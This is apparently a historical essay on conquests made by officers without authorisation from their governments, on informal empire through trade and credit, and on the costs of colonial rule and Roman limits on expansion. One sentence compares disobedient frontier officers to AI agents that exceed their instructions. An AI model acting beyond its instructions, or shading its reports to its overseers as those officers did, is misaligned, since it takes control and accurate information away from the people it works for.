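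Officers could also exaggerate the disorder or create it. When the Japanese army in Manchuria wanted to occupy the city of Kirin in 1931, it sent agents to stir up unrest there and then moved in, claiming to protect Japanese residents.

Fear of looking weak could also lead to conquest. In 1843 British troops under Sir Charles Napier conquered Sind, in what is now southern Pakistan, without authority from London. *Inadvertent Expansion* reproduces a letter to Queen Victoria that October in which Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general of India, defended the conquest. He wrote that a balance of power kept the peace in Europe, but that the British had overthrown any balance in India and "to exist we must continue to be supreme". He argued that the least sign of hesitation would unite everyone against a foreign and unpopular government.

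This argument implies that a power with a decisive advantage can never safely stop conquering, because any independent neighbour might start a coalition against it. India's recent history only partly supported Ellenborough's argument, since the coalition that Indian states formed against the East India Company around 1780 soon broke up. He was also defending a conquest that had already happened, and his reasoning would have justified taking any independent state in India.

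### Why officers attack and governments keep the land

The political scientist Nicholas Anderson divides such conquests into two steps in his paper *Push and Pull on the Periphery* (2022) and his book *Inadvertent Expansion* (2024). First, an agent of the state, such as an officer, a colonial official or a chartered company, seizes foreign territory without authorization. Leaders in the capital then decide whether to keep it. Anderson calls the result inadvertent because the government did not plan it, even though the agent did.

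The first step is a principal-agent problem, which also arises when AI agents exceed their instructions. In 1850, when a Russian explorer annexed the Amur basin on his own initiative, officials in St Petersburg had to wait at least five months for a reply to any letter they sent him. An officer's reports were often the only news a government had, so he could inflate threats and leave out his own mistakes. Officers might also ignore orders that arrived in time. Thomas Bugeaud, who fought for France in Algeria, advised commanders to burn their instructions so they wouldn't be tempted to read them.

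Officers and ministers wanted different things partly because they had different jobs. A minister had to think about the budget, politics at home and the other great powers, while an officer on the border saw one threat or opportunity at close range. The officer might also win promotion or fame from a conquest. Ministers could try to appoint obedient men, but an empire had many remote posts to fill and few good candidates.

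Once an agent has taken a territory, the cost of winning it is sunk, so leaders face a different choice than before. Suppose holding a territory is worth 200 after governing costs, and taking it costs 250. A government that cared only about revenue would not order the conquest. But if an officer has already spent the 250, keeping the territory is worth 200 and returning it is worth nothing. So a government can refuse to order a conquest and later keep the territory without contradicting itself.

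Pressure at home makes withdrawal even harder. Newspapers and opposition politicians tend to side with their countrymen, no matter how the fighting began. Some agents planned for this. When Cecil Rhodes organised the occupation of what became Rhodesia in 1890, he recruited young men from influential families so that the British government would feel obliged to rescue them if they got into trouble.

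National honour has a similar effect. Leaders who would have lost no prestige by leaving a place alone may fear looking weak if they give it back. Tsar Nicholas I held that the Russian flag, once raised over the Amur basin, must never come down.

Anderson argues that leaders give territory back mainly because of geopolitical risk, meaning the danger of economic isolation, war with a strong regional state or a crisis with another great power. Leaders who learn of a conquest afterwards have had no chance to choose the moment or prepare for these dangers, as they could have if they had planned it. Other reasons sometimes matter too. In 1835 the British colonial secretary gave up the Transkei, in southern Africa, partly because he thought it worthless and partly because the treatment of its people had disgusted the public.

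### How often it happened

Anderson listed 258 successful expansions by great powers between 1816 and 2014. Anderson counted an expansion as unauthorised if one primary source or at least two secondary sources indicated that no senior leader in the capital had approved it in advance. Of the 251 expansions that could be classified, 55 (22 per cent) were unauthorised. The earliest was Florida in 1818 and the latest was Manchuria in 1932. France and Britain together made 39 of them.

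Unauthorised expansion was much more common in places that the global telegraph network had not reached.

| | Unauthorised | Ordered | Unauthorised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph station in the territory | 10 | 121 | 8% |
| No telegraph station | 45 | 75 | 38% |

Part of this gap arises because governments ordered more conquests in places with a telegraph, which lowers the unauthorised share there. But if they had ordered only 75 there, as they did elsewhere, the share would still have been just 12 per cent. Geopolitical risk also made a difference. Where it was high, 9 per cent of expansions were unauthorised, compared with 32 per cent elsewhere.

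The telegraph spread over time and tended to reach nearby places first, so the gap might be due to date or distance. Anderson controlled for both, and for whether the expansion was part of a wider war, whether the state used force or diplomacy, and the state's administrative capacity, type of government and relative power. With these controls, a telegraph station lowered the estimated chance that an expansion was unauthorised by 23 percentage points, and high risk lowered it by 14. The telegraph result held up in further checks. The risk result was no longer statistically significant once Anderson allowed for sub-Saharan Africa, where 24 of the 55 unauthorised cases happened, so it may partly reflect something particular to that region.

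The list leaves out failures, because seizures that governments quietly disowned seldom left much of a record. The 22 per cent is therefore the unauthorised share of the territory that states kept. It does not measure how often officers disobeyed, or how often governments kept what those officers took. If governments had returned half of all unauthorised seizures, there would have been 110 seizures instead of 55. The omission matters most for the finding on risk, because nobody can tell from a list of successes whether officers held back in dangerous places or attacked there as often as anywhere and had to give the land back. For that reason, Anderson also compared seizures that governments kept with similar ones that they returned.

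### Tashkent and Ili, and Tonkin twice

In 1864 the Russian officer Mikhail Cherniaev had orders to help join two lines of forts on the Kazakh steppe. He did so by June, and in September he took the city of Chimkent, acting, he said, on his own responsibility. The war minister, Dmitry Miliutin, asked who could guarantee that Cherniaev would not go on to Tashkent. Cherniaev tried to storm it within weeks and failed.

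The following February, ministers ordered him to do nothing without specific instructions. They preferred to influence Tashkent from outside, as a form of informal empire. In June 1865 he took the city anyway, with 1,950 men against about 30,000, and 28 of his men died. According to *Inadvertent Expansion*, Tsar Alexander II called the affair "glorious". Gorchakov had wanted Tashkent to stay independent, but he considered it unthinkable to give way once the emir of neighbouring Bukhara was demanding a Russian withdrawal. Britain hardly objected, and Russia annexed the city in 1866.

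Konstantin von Kaufman, the governor-general of the new territory, occupied the Ili valley in western China in 1871, a year after the government had rejected his proposal to do so. China had lost control of the area to a Muslim rebellion, and Russia promised to return the valley once Chinese rule was secure again. By 1878 a Chinese army had retaken everything around the valley. Russian ministers stalled because they worried about prestige and the newspapers. But they had only about 5,000 troops in the area, believed that China had as many as 180,000, and had just paid for a war with the Ottoman Empire. In 1881 they agreed to hand back almost all of the valley in return for nine million roubles.

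France faced the same choice twice over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam. In 1873 the governor of the French colony in the south sent a young naval officer, Francis Garnier, to settle a trading dispute in Hanoi. The prime minister had already told the governor not to involve France in Tonkin under any circumstances. Garnier captured Hanoi's citadel in under two hours and took the main towns of the Red River delta within a month, before a band of Chinese river pirates killed him. Ministers in Paris ordered a complete withdrawal. *Inadvertent Expansion* quotes letters in which they worried about the reaction of Britain and of Germany, which had defeated France in 1871.

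In 1882 another naval officer, Henri Rivière, went to Hanoi with orders to avoid gunfire. He demanded the surrender of the citadel the day after 250 more French troops arrived, according to McAleavy's *Henri Rivière*. He took it, and in March 1883 he took another downriver, hoping to force his government to act. The same pirates killed him in May. By then Jules Ferry's cabinet had decided to make Tonkin a protectorate, and the Chamber of Deputies voted the money unanimously on the day news of his death reached Paris. Ministers said that French honour was at stake and wrongly assumed that China, to which Vietnam paid tribute, would not fight. By the time the war with China ended in 1885, France had lost more than 4,000 killed and wounded in Vietnam and China, and more than 5,000 soldiers to disease.

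The two French cases are weaker evidence than they look. Ministers saw more danger in keeping Tonkin in 1874 than in 1883, but they had less to fear from giving it up, because the public cared little about it. Anderson also defines geopolitical risk as an objective condition, but in 1883 the danger was real and ministers failed to see it. The cases therefore fit a more modest claim, that leaders give territory back when they believe keeping it is dangerous.

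### Disobedience by telegraph

Slow communication cannot explain the Japanese conquest of Manchuria. In 1931 officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese garrison there, planned to blow up a stretch of railway, blame Chinese troops and invade. Rumours reached Tokyo weeks beforehand, and the War Ministry sent a general to stop them. According to *Inadvertent Expansion*, a sympathiser at army headquarters cabled a warning to the plotters, who brought the attack forward by nine days. When the general arrived, one of the plotters had him taken to a restaurant, where he eventually passed out. They set off the explosion that night, 18 September. The cabinet met at eight the next morning and by evening had sent an order not to widen the fighting, which the army ignored.

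Ministers in Tokyo knew enough to act in time, but they had little authority over the army. Under the constitution, the army answered to the emperor instead of the cabinet, and the army minister could bring down a government by resigning. The press and public supported the invasion, officers plotted coups, and in May 1932 a group of officers murdered the prime minister. The cabinet had feared Soviet intervention and trade sanctions. Opposition to the conquest faded as it became clear that neither was coming, and Japan kept Manchuria as a puppet state.

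The Italian government also had an unreliable army and heard rumours of assassins. In September 1919 the nationalist poet Gabriele D'Annunzio set out with 186 soldiers to seize the Adriatic port of Fiume, now Rijeka in Croatia. Many of the troops sent to stop him joined him, and he arrived with at least 2,000. But the United States, Britain and France insisted that he leave, and Italy depended on American credit. The government blockaded the city, negotiated for more than a year, and in December 1920 had a warship shell his palace.

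The telegraph therefore helps a government whose officers will obey an order if it arrives in time, but is much less useful to one that cannot punish officers who refuse. This may be why unauthorised conquest has not disappeared. *Inadvertent Expansion* cites data suggesting that soldiers acted without civilian orders in about one in five attempts at conquest since 1950, and gives examples from Nigeria, Thailand and Ecuador.

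### Was disobedience a convenient excuse?

A government could gain from letting a conquest look unauthorised. Ministers could keep the land if rivals accepted the conquest, or blame the officer if rivals objected. This complicates Anderson's comparisons, because a government that secretly wanted territory would have behaved much like a reluctant one, keeping Tashkent, where Britain made no trouble, and returning Ili, where China was ready to fight.

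Some of the evidence suggests that governments were happy to be disobeyed. Cherniaev, who had orders to use force only in extreme necessity, bombarded a town that fired on him during a scouting mission in 1863. Ministers praised the result and gave him a larger command. They already planned to take Chimkent eventually, so when he took it against orders, he was disobeying them mainly about the timing. The tsar decorated him for it. Ministers later had him recalled for disobedience and mismanagement, but he returned to Tashkent as governor-general in 1882. The two chief planners of the Manchurian invasion both became generals, and D'Annunzio went unpunished. The French navy ministry sent Rivière 700 more men after he had exceeded his orders. Kocak (2007) argues that French colonial policy under Ferry had no worked-out plan and that men on the spot shaped it to suit themselves, which points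 to opportunism more than to a secret design.

The best evidence of whether a government really opposed a conquest is the confidential papers written before it, because ministers had no need to pretend in letters that foreigners would not see. Judged by these papers, the French government of 1873 and the Japanese cabinet of 1931 were opposed. One French minister noted in the margin of a letter from the governor in Saigon that the governor insisted on waging war and that it was important to stop him. Governments also did not always choose aggressive men. Rivière was a 54-year-old novelist with little interest in colonies, and his superior had vouched for his caution. The Russian papers are more ambiguous, because the ministers objected to Cherniaev's conquests but the tsar, whose opinion counted most, was delighted by them.

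Anderson's count of unauthorised conquests could be too high or too low. A minister's private hint leaves no document, so some of the 55 unauthorised conquests may have had approval. Leaders also had reason to hide that they had lost control, so some of the 196 conquests classed as ordered may not have been.

Rewards could encourage disobedience even if every government was sincere. An officer who saw Cherniaev's medal could reasonably conclude that success would excuse almost anything. In February 1932, the Japanese prime minister Inukai Tsuyoshi, whom officers murdered later that year, wrote that he feared officers would come to count on approval after the fact.

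### Whose decision was it?

Fearon's and Gilpin's theories assume a single decision-maker, but in about a fifth of the expansions on Anderson's list, the government chose only to keep the territory after someone else had chosen to attack. Such a conquest is poor evidence that the government wanted to use its advantage, though keeping the land shows what it was prepared to accept. Governments still ordered more than three quarters of the expansions, so disobedient officers were not the main reason empires grew.

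A very large advantage makes it easier for commanders to disobey. Cherniaev could take Tashkent with the men he had, whereas against a stronger enemy he would have needed reinforcements, which ministers could have refused. Keeping the peace also requires every commander on the frontier to hold back. If an empire has 20 frontier commanders, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of seizing territory in a given year, the chance that none of them does so that year is only about 36 per cent. A government that wants to keep its present borders must therefore be able to stop its own officers, or be willing to give back what they take.

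## What imperial accounts show about rule and informal control

A government can gain another country's trade without ruling that country. Before Cherniaev took Tashkent, Russian ministers hoped to influence the city from outside. The East India Company left many princes on their thrones. Gallagher and Robinson (1953), in *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, described British policy throughout the nineteenth century as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary". They argued that Britain annexed territory only where informal control failed.

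Britain took New Zealand, Natal, the Punjab, Sind and Hong Kong, among other places, between 1841 and 1851, when earlier historians had thought its belief in free trade made it indifferent to empire. Those historians thought it became enthusiastic only after about 1880, but its ministers were still reluctant to annex land then. In 1888 the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, refused to help missionaries in Nyasaland, now Malawi, because it would mean "tremendous sacrifices for a very doubtful gain". Britain made the region a protectorate three years later. Britons had nearly £1.2 billion in credit abroad by 1880, but no more than a sixth of it was in the empire.

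The thesis is hard to refute, much like Gilpin's rule about expansion, because it can explain any annexation as a failure of informal control and any decision not to annex as proof that informal control was enough. Gallagher and Robinson also treat some annexations that London never ordered, such as Napier's conquest of Sind, as government policy. Their argument is therefore better evidence of what ministers wanted than of how Britain acquired each territory. According to Attard's *Informal Empire*, the term "informal empire" has remained contentious mainly because historians disagreed about whether to accept a new concept of empire. Besseghini (2025) reports that the term has recently returned to historical writing with new strength.

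### Treaties, loans, warships and local partners

Britain's most common tool was a treaty of free trade and friendship, negotiated with a weaker state or forced on it. In 1807 the British navy carried the Portuguese royal family to Brazil to escape Napoleon. Three years later the grateful court signed a treaty that set a lower tariff on British goods than on Portugal's own. Britain made similar treaties with the Ottoman Empire, Persia, Siam and Japan. Loans gave British creditors influence over governments that needed to borrow again, and Britain could send warships to threaten those that refused to cooperate.

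Local partners greatly reduced the need for British pressure. Landowners and merchants who lived by exporting to Britain had their own reasons to support a government that protected property and kept the ports open. Informal control took the fewest resources where such people were already in power.

Informal control also needed a local state that was neither too strong nor too weak. The United States was too strong. British investors hoped to make the Midwest a supplier of raw materials, as they had made the cotton South, but American manufacturers won protective tariffs. Russia refused free trade and Britain could not compel it, so Britain encouraged grain exports from the Ottoman Empire instead. Gallagher and Robinson thought much of tropical Africa presented the opposite problem, because it had few large states for Britain to work through, and by the 1880s European rivals were claiming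 the land.

### Argentina and the power of credit

When Britain recognised the new Spanish American republics in the 1820s, the foreign secretary, George Canning, wrote of Spanish America that "if we do not mismanage our affairs sadly she is English". His plan soon went wrong in Argentina. Trade enriched Buenos Aires while the interior fell behind, civil war followed, and British investment collapsed in 1827. General Juan Manuel de Rosas then took power and would not cooperate with Britain. Gallagher and Robinson themselves say that the attraction of British trade did more to remove him than Britain's interventions on the River Plate in the 1840s.

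The historian D. C. M. Platt argued that Britain had very little influence in Latin America at this time because the region hardly took part in world markets until about 1860, its people made many goods for themselves, and British ministers did not think it their job to win markets for merchants. In *Anatomy of Autonomy (Whatever That May Mean)*, a reply to Stanley and Barbara Stein, he maintained that Mexico exported too little for Britain to have been critical to its growth. The Steins had pointed out in *D. C. M. Platt The Anatomy of Autonomy* that he accepted some cases of dependence, such as Amazonian rubber, but not Brazil's much longer reliance on coffee.

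Hopkins (1994), in *Informal Empire in Argentina*, accepted Platt's case for the years before about 1870 but not for the years after. He used the political economist Susan Strange's distinction between the power to set the terms on which others bargain and the power to win a particular bargain. Argentina could negotiate hard over the details of a loan, but London decided what a country had to do to borrow at all. By 1914 foreigners, mainly British, owned about half of Argentina's fixed assets other than land. In 1913 about 28 per cent of Argentina's trade was with Britain, while less than 5 per cent of Britain's was with Argentina.

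A debt crisis in 1890 nearly ruined the London bank Barings and tested this relationship. Argentina reached a settlement in 1893 and resumed full interest payments in 1897, a year early. To meet the terms, it sold state railways to foreign companies, most of them British. Two of its largest banks had failed, which left a British bank dominant. Hopkins points out that some people in Buenos Aires feared British intervention during the crisis, and that no one in London had a similar fear of Argentina.

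British ministers did little to bring this about. Charles Jones, in *‘Business Imperialism’ and Argentina, 1875–1900*, takes it as agreed that they disliked intervening for investors. The pressure came mostly from lenders, and Argentina's leaders wanted to borrow again. This makes the case hard to classify, because a government that repays its debts to protect its credit behaves much like one under foreign control. Andrew Thompson, whose survey Hopkins was answering, thought that Argentina had kept its autonomy and that both countries gained from the trade. Hopkins replied that both sides can gain from an unequal relationship. Even so, he preferred the term "informal imperialism", meaning a process that erodes sovereignty, because "empire" suggests control as complete as that over a colony. Britain's hold on Argentina was real but narrow, and it depended on London being the only place where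 Argentina could raise so much money.

### The Chinese treaty ports

Britain relied much more on force in China. After the First Opium War, the Treaty of Nanjing of 1842 opened five ports to British trade and gave Britain Hong Kong. Dean (1976), in *British Informal Empire*, describes how Britain's privileges grew. British subjects in the treaty ports answered to their own consuls instead of Chinese courts. Treaties fixed the customs duties, so China could not protect its industries with tariffs. From 1854 a customs service under foreign direction collected the duties at Shanghai, and later spread to the other treaty ports under largely British leadership. The service also brought the Chinese government reliable revenue, which gave officials in Peking a reason to keep it.

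British officials did not want to govern another India. When merchants asked in 1862 for Shanghai to become a free port, the Foreign Office refused, because pressuring China to agree would have damaged trade in the long run. Britain also helped China's imperial government defeat the Taiping rebels, because it needed a government that could keep order and carry out the treaties.

Dean nevertheless concluded that China was not part of an informal empire, because Britain gained too little. China supplied 13.8 per cent of British imports in 1800 and only 3.2 per cent in 1870. It took 2.2 per cent of British exports in 1835, before the treaties, and 2.4 per cent in 1865. British investors put very little money into China and lent nothing to its central government until 1876.

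These figures show that control was not very profitable, but a country can control another without profiting much from it, and China could not set its own tariffs. Dean also pointed out that Chinese dynasties had employed foreigners, including Mongols and Jesuits, for centuries. That may explain why officials tolerated a foreign-run customs service, but the Jesuits had not arrived under a treaty that followed a military defeat. The trade figures are more useful as evidence about the limits of force, because British warships could open a port but could not make Chinese households buy British cloth.

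### How informal control failed in Egypt

In Egypt, foreign lending weakened the government that the lenders depended on. The khedive, who ruled Egypt under the Ottoman sultan, had borrowed heavily, and by the 1870s the country's finances had collapsed. Britain and France took joint control of them to protect the bondholders. This angered many Egyptians, and in 1881 an army officer, Ahmed Urabi, led a revolt that left the khedive unable to protect either the creditors or the Suez Canal, Britain's main route to India.

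Some members of William Gladstone's cabinet wanted to intervene in Egypt to secure the Suez Canal, some to protect the bondholders, and some to keep France out. They intended to restore the khedive and withdraw. But the invasion of 1882 so damaged the Egyptian government that, in Gallagher and Robinson's view, only British force could keep it going. "We have done our Egyptian business and we are an Egyptian government," Gladstone complained. British troops stayed until 1956.

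Egypt and Argentina ran into trouble with foreign debt within about fifteen years of each other, but Britain occupied only Egypt. Argentina's leaders wanted to restore their credit and stayed in power long enough to do it. Egypt also lay on the route to India, so the British had more to lose there if the government collapsed. Two cases are not enough to tell which difference mattered more. Egypt shows how a stronger power can end up governing a country without having planned to, even when the orders come from its own capital. The stronger power's earlier demands may have weakened the local ruler so much that it has nobody left to work through.

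### American interventions in the Cold War

Trade with a dominated country may grow for ordinary commercial reasons, so it is hard to tell how much of it the domination caused. Daniel Berger, William Easterly, Nathan Nunn and Shanker Satyanath tried to separate the two by studying what happened to trade after the US Central Intelligence Agency intervened in other countries during the Cold War. NYU DRI's *Our Research*, the publications list of a development institute at New York University, summarises their paper *Commercial Imperialism?*

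After an intervention, the country imported much more from the United States, but its exports to the United States did not change. A general fall in the cost of trade should have raised both. The new imports were mostly goods that American firms were relatively bad at producing, which buyers should not have favoured if they were choosing freely. The researchers also ruled out American loans and grants, and changes in political ideology, as explanations. These findings are better evidence than the Chinese trade figures that political influence can create sales. They do not show that the United States as a whole profited, because the interventions may have cost more than exporters gained.

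### Who paid for the British empire

The question of who gained and who paid also applies to formal rule. Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback tried to answer it for Britain between 1860 and 1912 in *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), whose results Balachandran (1990) sets out in *Imperialism*. Davis and Huttenback compared the profits of 482 British-owned firms working in Britain, the empire and foreign countries. Firms in the empire were generally the most profitable until the early 1880s, less profitable than the others from then until the early 1900s, and then slightly more profitable than firms in Britain.

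The largest cost of the empire was defence. Britain spent just over £1 per resident on defence each year, and would have saved £0.63 of that by spending at the level of France and Germany. Davis and Huttenback put the whole cost of the empire at £0.71 a head for defence and subsidies, or £0.95 with cheap loans and the services of the government's purchasing agents. They also examined the shareholder registers of 260 firms and found that aristocrats, other members of the elite and London businessmen were especially likely to hold shares in the empire. The middle classes, meanwhile, paid a disproportionate share of the taxes.

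A few people can gain from a colony while their country loses. Suppose a colony earns its investors £5 million a year and costs British taxpayers £8 million, a tenth of which the investors pay. The investors gain £4.2 million, everyone else in Britain loses £7.2 million, and the country as a whole is £3 million worse off. If the investors have influence in Parliament, Britain may keep the colony anyway.

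Patrick O'Brien reached a similar conclusion in 1988. In *The Costs and Benefits of British Imperialism 1846-1914*, he argued that spending on the empire was neither necessary nor sufficient for British growth, and that it took the place of social reform at home. The historians Paul Kennedy and Avner Offer replied that such estimates exaggerated the military cost. Offer found that British defence spending compared well with that of France and Germany. The comparison is difficult partly because France and Germany conscripted their soldiers, who cost the budget less than British volunteers. Offer also criticised how Davis and Huttenback had calculated investors' returns from company accounts.

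It is also hard to estimate what Britain would have spent without an empire. Britain would still have needed a navy to protect its trade and coast, so only part of the naval budget was a cost of empire. Balachandran also objected that Davis and Huttenback said too little about how trade and payments within the empire brought money back to London. Their finding that Britain lost overall is therefore less certain than their finding about who held the shares.

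The argument is still political in Britain. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, published a book claiming that slavery and colonialism did little for British growth. *Imperial Mismeasurement* (Lester, 2024) attacked the book. Even if the book's claim were correct, some Britons could still have gained a lot, and the people they ruled could still have lost a lot.

### A cheap empire for France

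French taxpayers paid little for most of their empire. Huillery (2014), in *The Black Man's Burden*, used colonial budgets to calculate what French West Africa cost them. The colony took 0.29 per cent of French public spending, which *Africans Covered 98% of the Cost of Administering Colonial French West Africa* gives as the average for 1844 to 1957. Only 0.05 per cent of French public spending went to the region's development, and the rest paid for the army and central administration. France supplied about 2 per cent of the colony's public revenue. Nearly all the rest came from Africans, and a disproportionate share of it went to the salaries of French officials.

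Huillery and three other economists later extended the calculation to nearly the whole French empire. In *Colonialism on the Cheap* (Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues, 2024), they found that the empire cost 1.3 per cent of French GDP on average between 1833 and 1962, and that more than four fifths of this was military spending.

| Share of French GDP | Total cost | Development aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–1869 | 0.36% | 0.04% |
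| 1870–1919 | 0.52% | 0.08% |
| 1920–1939 | 0.62% | 0.02% |
| 1946–1962 | 3.18% | 0.58% |

The aid figures count loans that the colonies probably never repaid, so they are more likely to be too high than too low. The jump after 1945 came mostly from the wars against independence movements in Indochina and Algeria. At the height of these wars, the empire took up to 16 per cent of the French central government's spending. Governing had been cheap while the colonised people paid most of the cost and did not revolt on a large scale. But cost alone cannot explain why France left, because it also gave up West Africa, where it was not fighting a major war.

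These results contradict the historian Jacques Marseille, who argued in 1984 that the empire was a heavy burden on France. Most French colonies imported more than they exported, and he inferred that French grants and investment must have covered the difference. Cogneau and colleagues found that military spending covered it. The colonies' trade deficits averaged 5.1 per cent of their GDP, while France spent 6.7 per cent of their GDP on soldiers' pay and other military costs within the colonies. The researchers also estimated that 4.5 per cent of colonial GDP left each year, probably as dividends, savings and money sent to relatives. This estimate is what remained after they counted every flow they could measure, so it includes any errors in those measurements.

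Settlers and officials benefited from this arrangement. In 1925 Europeans made up 9 per cent of French North Africa's population and received 49 per cent of its income, nearly ten times as much per person as everyone else. France spent half of its empire budget on Algeria, which had the most settlers but only a tenth of the empire's people. Indochina had few settlers, and for much of the colonial period its government paid more to France than it received in civil subsidies.

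How much a coloniser gains also depends on the relative size of the two economies. The economist Angus Maddison used export surpluses to estimate how much wealth left the colonies between 1868 and 1938. India's surplus was worth 0.9 to 1.7 per cent of its own output and 0.5 to 1.1 per cent of Britain's. Indonesia's was worth 7.4 to 10.6 per cent of its own output and 5.5 to 8 per cent of the output of the Netherlands, a small country with a very populous colony. These estimates leave out the cost of conquest, but they are strong evidence that some colonies were profitable. Local taxes also covered most of the cost of India's army, as they had in Bengal under the East India Company.

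### Can a conqueror profit from a modern economy?

Liberman finds that a ruthless invader can profit from an industrial society because such societies produce far more than their people need to survive, which leaves more to take. Their people also depend on wages, rationed food and coal, and cannot easily retreat to a farm and live without the occupier's permission. Railways, telephones and police files could help a resistance movement, but they also help the occupier.

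Germany's occupation of France from 1940 is one of his main cases. The Germans demanded 20 million marks a day in occupation costs, far more than their garrison needed, and set an exchange rate that made French goods cheap for German buyers. French officials collected the taxes and French factories filled German orders, so the occupiers needed relatively few administrators of their own. Pizarro had similarly used an existing system of tribute.

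Less ruthless occupiers had more trouble. When French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr, Germany's main coalfield, in January 1923 to collect unpaid reparations, the German government paid miners and railwaymen to stop work. Coal deliveries collapsed, but the occupiers could hold out longer than the German government, which ran out of money and gave up that September. The mine owners then agreed to resume deliveries.

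Profits can also shrink over time. The Soviet Union took machinery and reparations from eastern Germany after 1945, but by the 1970s it was selling oil to its Eastern European allies below the world price. Liberman bases his conclusion on comparing the income from an occupation with the cost of running it. This leaves out the cost of the war that made the occupation possible and the enemies the conqueror makes. Germany collected payments from France for four years, until the coalition it had provoked drove it out.

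## Rulers who set limits on their own expansion

Historians can use imperial accounts to work out what a territory cost, but to learn whether that cost made a ruler stop expanding, they need the reasons that he and the people around him gave. Most of these statements come from the ruler's admirers or enemies, so it helps to compare them with what he did elsewhere at the same time and what his successors did later.

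### Rome after the Teutoburg Forest

When Augustus died in AD 14, his successor Tiberius had a document read to the Senate. In it, Augustus had listed the empire's soldiers, fleets, provinces, taxes and expenses in his own hand, and advised keeping the empire within its present limits. Tacitus, whose account Classical Wisdom reproduces, wrote that Augustus gave this advice "either from fear or out of jealousy". Augustus had reason to be afraid. He never replaced the three legions lost in the Teutoburg Forest five years earlier, so the other 25 had to guard every frontier. A bigger army would have meant higher taxes, and more troops for an ambitious general to turn against the emperor.

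Augustus may never have given this advice. Strgacich reports that the historians Josiah Ober and Iskander Rehman doubt that he did because the ancient accounts are inconsistent. Tacitus attaches the advice to the summary of resources, Cassius Dio puts it in a separate book of instructions, and the biographer Suetonius describes the emperor's papers without mentioning it. Ober suggests that Tiberius might have invented it to present a new policy as loyalty to Augustus.

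Cassius Dio adds that Augustus had always followed this principle. That is hard to believe, since Augustus annexed Egypt, fought for a decade in northern Spain and pushed the frontier to the Danube. Ancient Roman History 31-14's *Augustan Military Policy* notes that Dio has him make a similar claim in 20 BC, eight years before his armies began their long campaigns in Germany. The classicist Edwards thinks Augustus had no fixed plan of conquest and reacted to events in ways that saved face for Rome.

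Tiberius's actions are better evidence than the disputed advice. His nephew and adopted son Germanicus led several campaigns across the Rhine. Tacitus says Augustus had continued the war there more to wipe out the disgrace of the defeat than to gain territory. In AD 16 Germanicus asked for one more year to finish the war, but Tiberius called him home, arguing that Rome had had its revenge and could leave the tribes to their "internal feuds". Tacitus thought Tiberius was jealous. Timpe points out in *Der römische Verzicht auf die Okkupation Germaniens* that Tacitus is the only source for this story and makes it look as if Germanicus was about to win.

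Edwards gives reasons to doubt that he was. Rome had needed more than 200 years to control the Iberian Peninsula, which was much easier to surround, and Augustus's own general Agrippa had no idea how much land lay beyond the Rhine. Leaving the Germans to fight each other also worked. Within about five years, Rome's two most dangerous German opponents had fallen. Maroboduus had fled into exile, and Arminius, who had destroyed the three legions, had been killed by his own relatives.

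Tiberius did not object to annexation in principle. In AD 17 he lured Archelaus, the elderly king of Cappadocia in what is now Turkey, to Rome and put him on trial before the Senate. Archelaus died soon afterwards, and Tiberius made his kingdom a province. According to Tacitus, its revenue allowed him to halve a 1 per cent tax. He also annexed neighbouring Commagene. His choice to give up on Germany but take Cappadocia shows that he was weighing costs and dangers, whatever he said about Augustus's wishes.

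### Britain and the price of a triumph

The geographer Strabo, who wrote under Augustus and Tiberius, made an early comparison of conquest with informal control and concluded that Rome was better off leaving Britain alone. In a passage reproduced by The Celtic Literature Collective, he calculates that collecting tribute there would take at least one legion and some cavalry, whose cost would cancel out the tribute. Rome already taxed the trade between Britain and Gaul, and it would have to lower those duties if it also demanded tribute. He adds that using force would be dangerous.

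Strabo may have been justifying a decision that Augustus had made for other reasons. In the *Agricola* (IntraText), Tacitus writes that Rome long neglected Britain, and that Augustus called this policy and Tiberius called it an inherited maxim. Rome kept to the maxim until Claudius invaded in AD 43. Suetonius explains in *The Life of Claudius* that the Senate had voted Claudius the dress of a triumphing general, but he wanted to earn a real triumph and thought Britain the best place to do it. Soldiers had put him on the throne two years earlier, after the murder of his nephew Caligula, and he had no military reputation of his own. A victory in Britain was therefore more useful to the emperor than before, although the island had not become more profitable.

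Strabo's estimate of the cost was far too low. Claudius sent about four legions, and Rome kept at least three in Britain for most of the next two centuries. If the tribute covered only one, the rest of the empire had to pay for the others. Rome would have paid most of those soldiers wherever they were, so part of what it gave up by holding Britain was the chance to use them elsewhere. In the second century the historian Appian wrote that even the better part of Britain, which Rome held, was "not of much use".

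Appian also says he saw ambassadors from poor peoples come to Rome to offer their peoples as subjects, and that the emperor refused them as useless. Yet the emperors kept other provinces that cost more than they paid, because they thought giving them up would be dishonourable. They apparently considered money when deciding whether to take a territory and honour when deciding whether to keep it, as French and Russian ministers did with the conquests of their disobedient officers.

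### Hadrian gives land back

The emperor Trajan conquered Dacia, in what is now Romania, by 106. In his last years he invaded the Parthian empire and created the provinces of Armenia, Mesopotamia and Assyria. He died in August 117, and his successor Hadrian gave up all three almost at once. Spartianus, in *The Life of Hadrian*, explains that the conquered nations were in revolt while Rome also faced trouble in Britain, Egypt, Palestine, North Africa and on the Danube. Hadrian cited the Roman statesman Cato, who had argued that Rome should declare the Macedonians free because it could not hold them.

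"Spartianus" is probably an invented name, used by a much later writer who is often unreliable. But Encyclopaedia Iranica agrees that Rome had never securely held the provinces beyond the Euphrates, so Hadrian was largely recognising that he had lost them. In Cato's example, Rome freed the Macedonians in 167 BC but annexed their country about twenty years later.

Hadrian also thought of leaving Dacia. Eutropius writes in his *Short History* that Hadrian's friends dissuaded him because Trajan had moved so many settlers there, and withdrawal would have left them to the barbarians. Hadrian did give up some land between the Carpathians and the Black Sea, as *The Time Travelling Emperor* notes, but Rome held the rest of Dacia until the 270s.

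Hadrian's withdrawal from the east made him enemies. The Saturday Evening Post's *When an Empire Withdrew from an Unwinnable War* (2021) quotes Cassius Dio's complaint that the Romans had suffered there "for nothing", and reports that Hadrian removed several of Trajan's generals because he feared they would rebel. Spartianus writes that Hadrian tried to deflect blame for his unpopular measures by pretending that Trajan had secretly ordered them. If Ober is right about Tiberius, both Tiberius and Hadrian used a dead conqueror's authority to make restraint acceptable.

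Eutropius and another late historian, Festus, accused Hadrian of envying Trajan's glory. He was one of three emperors whom Roman writers suspected of jealousy for refusing to expand the empire or telling others not to. These accusations are little evidence of the emperors' motives, but they show that educated Romans had a low opinion of rulers who stopped expanding.

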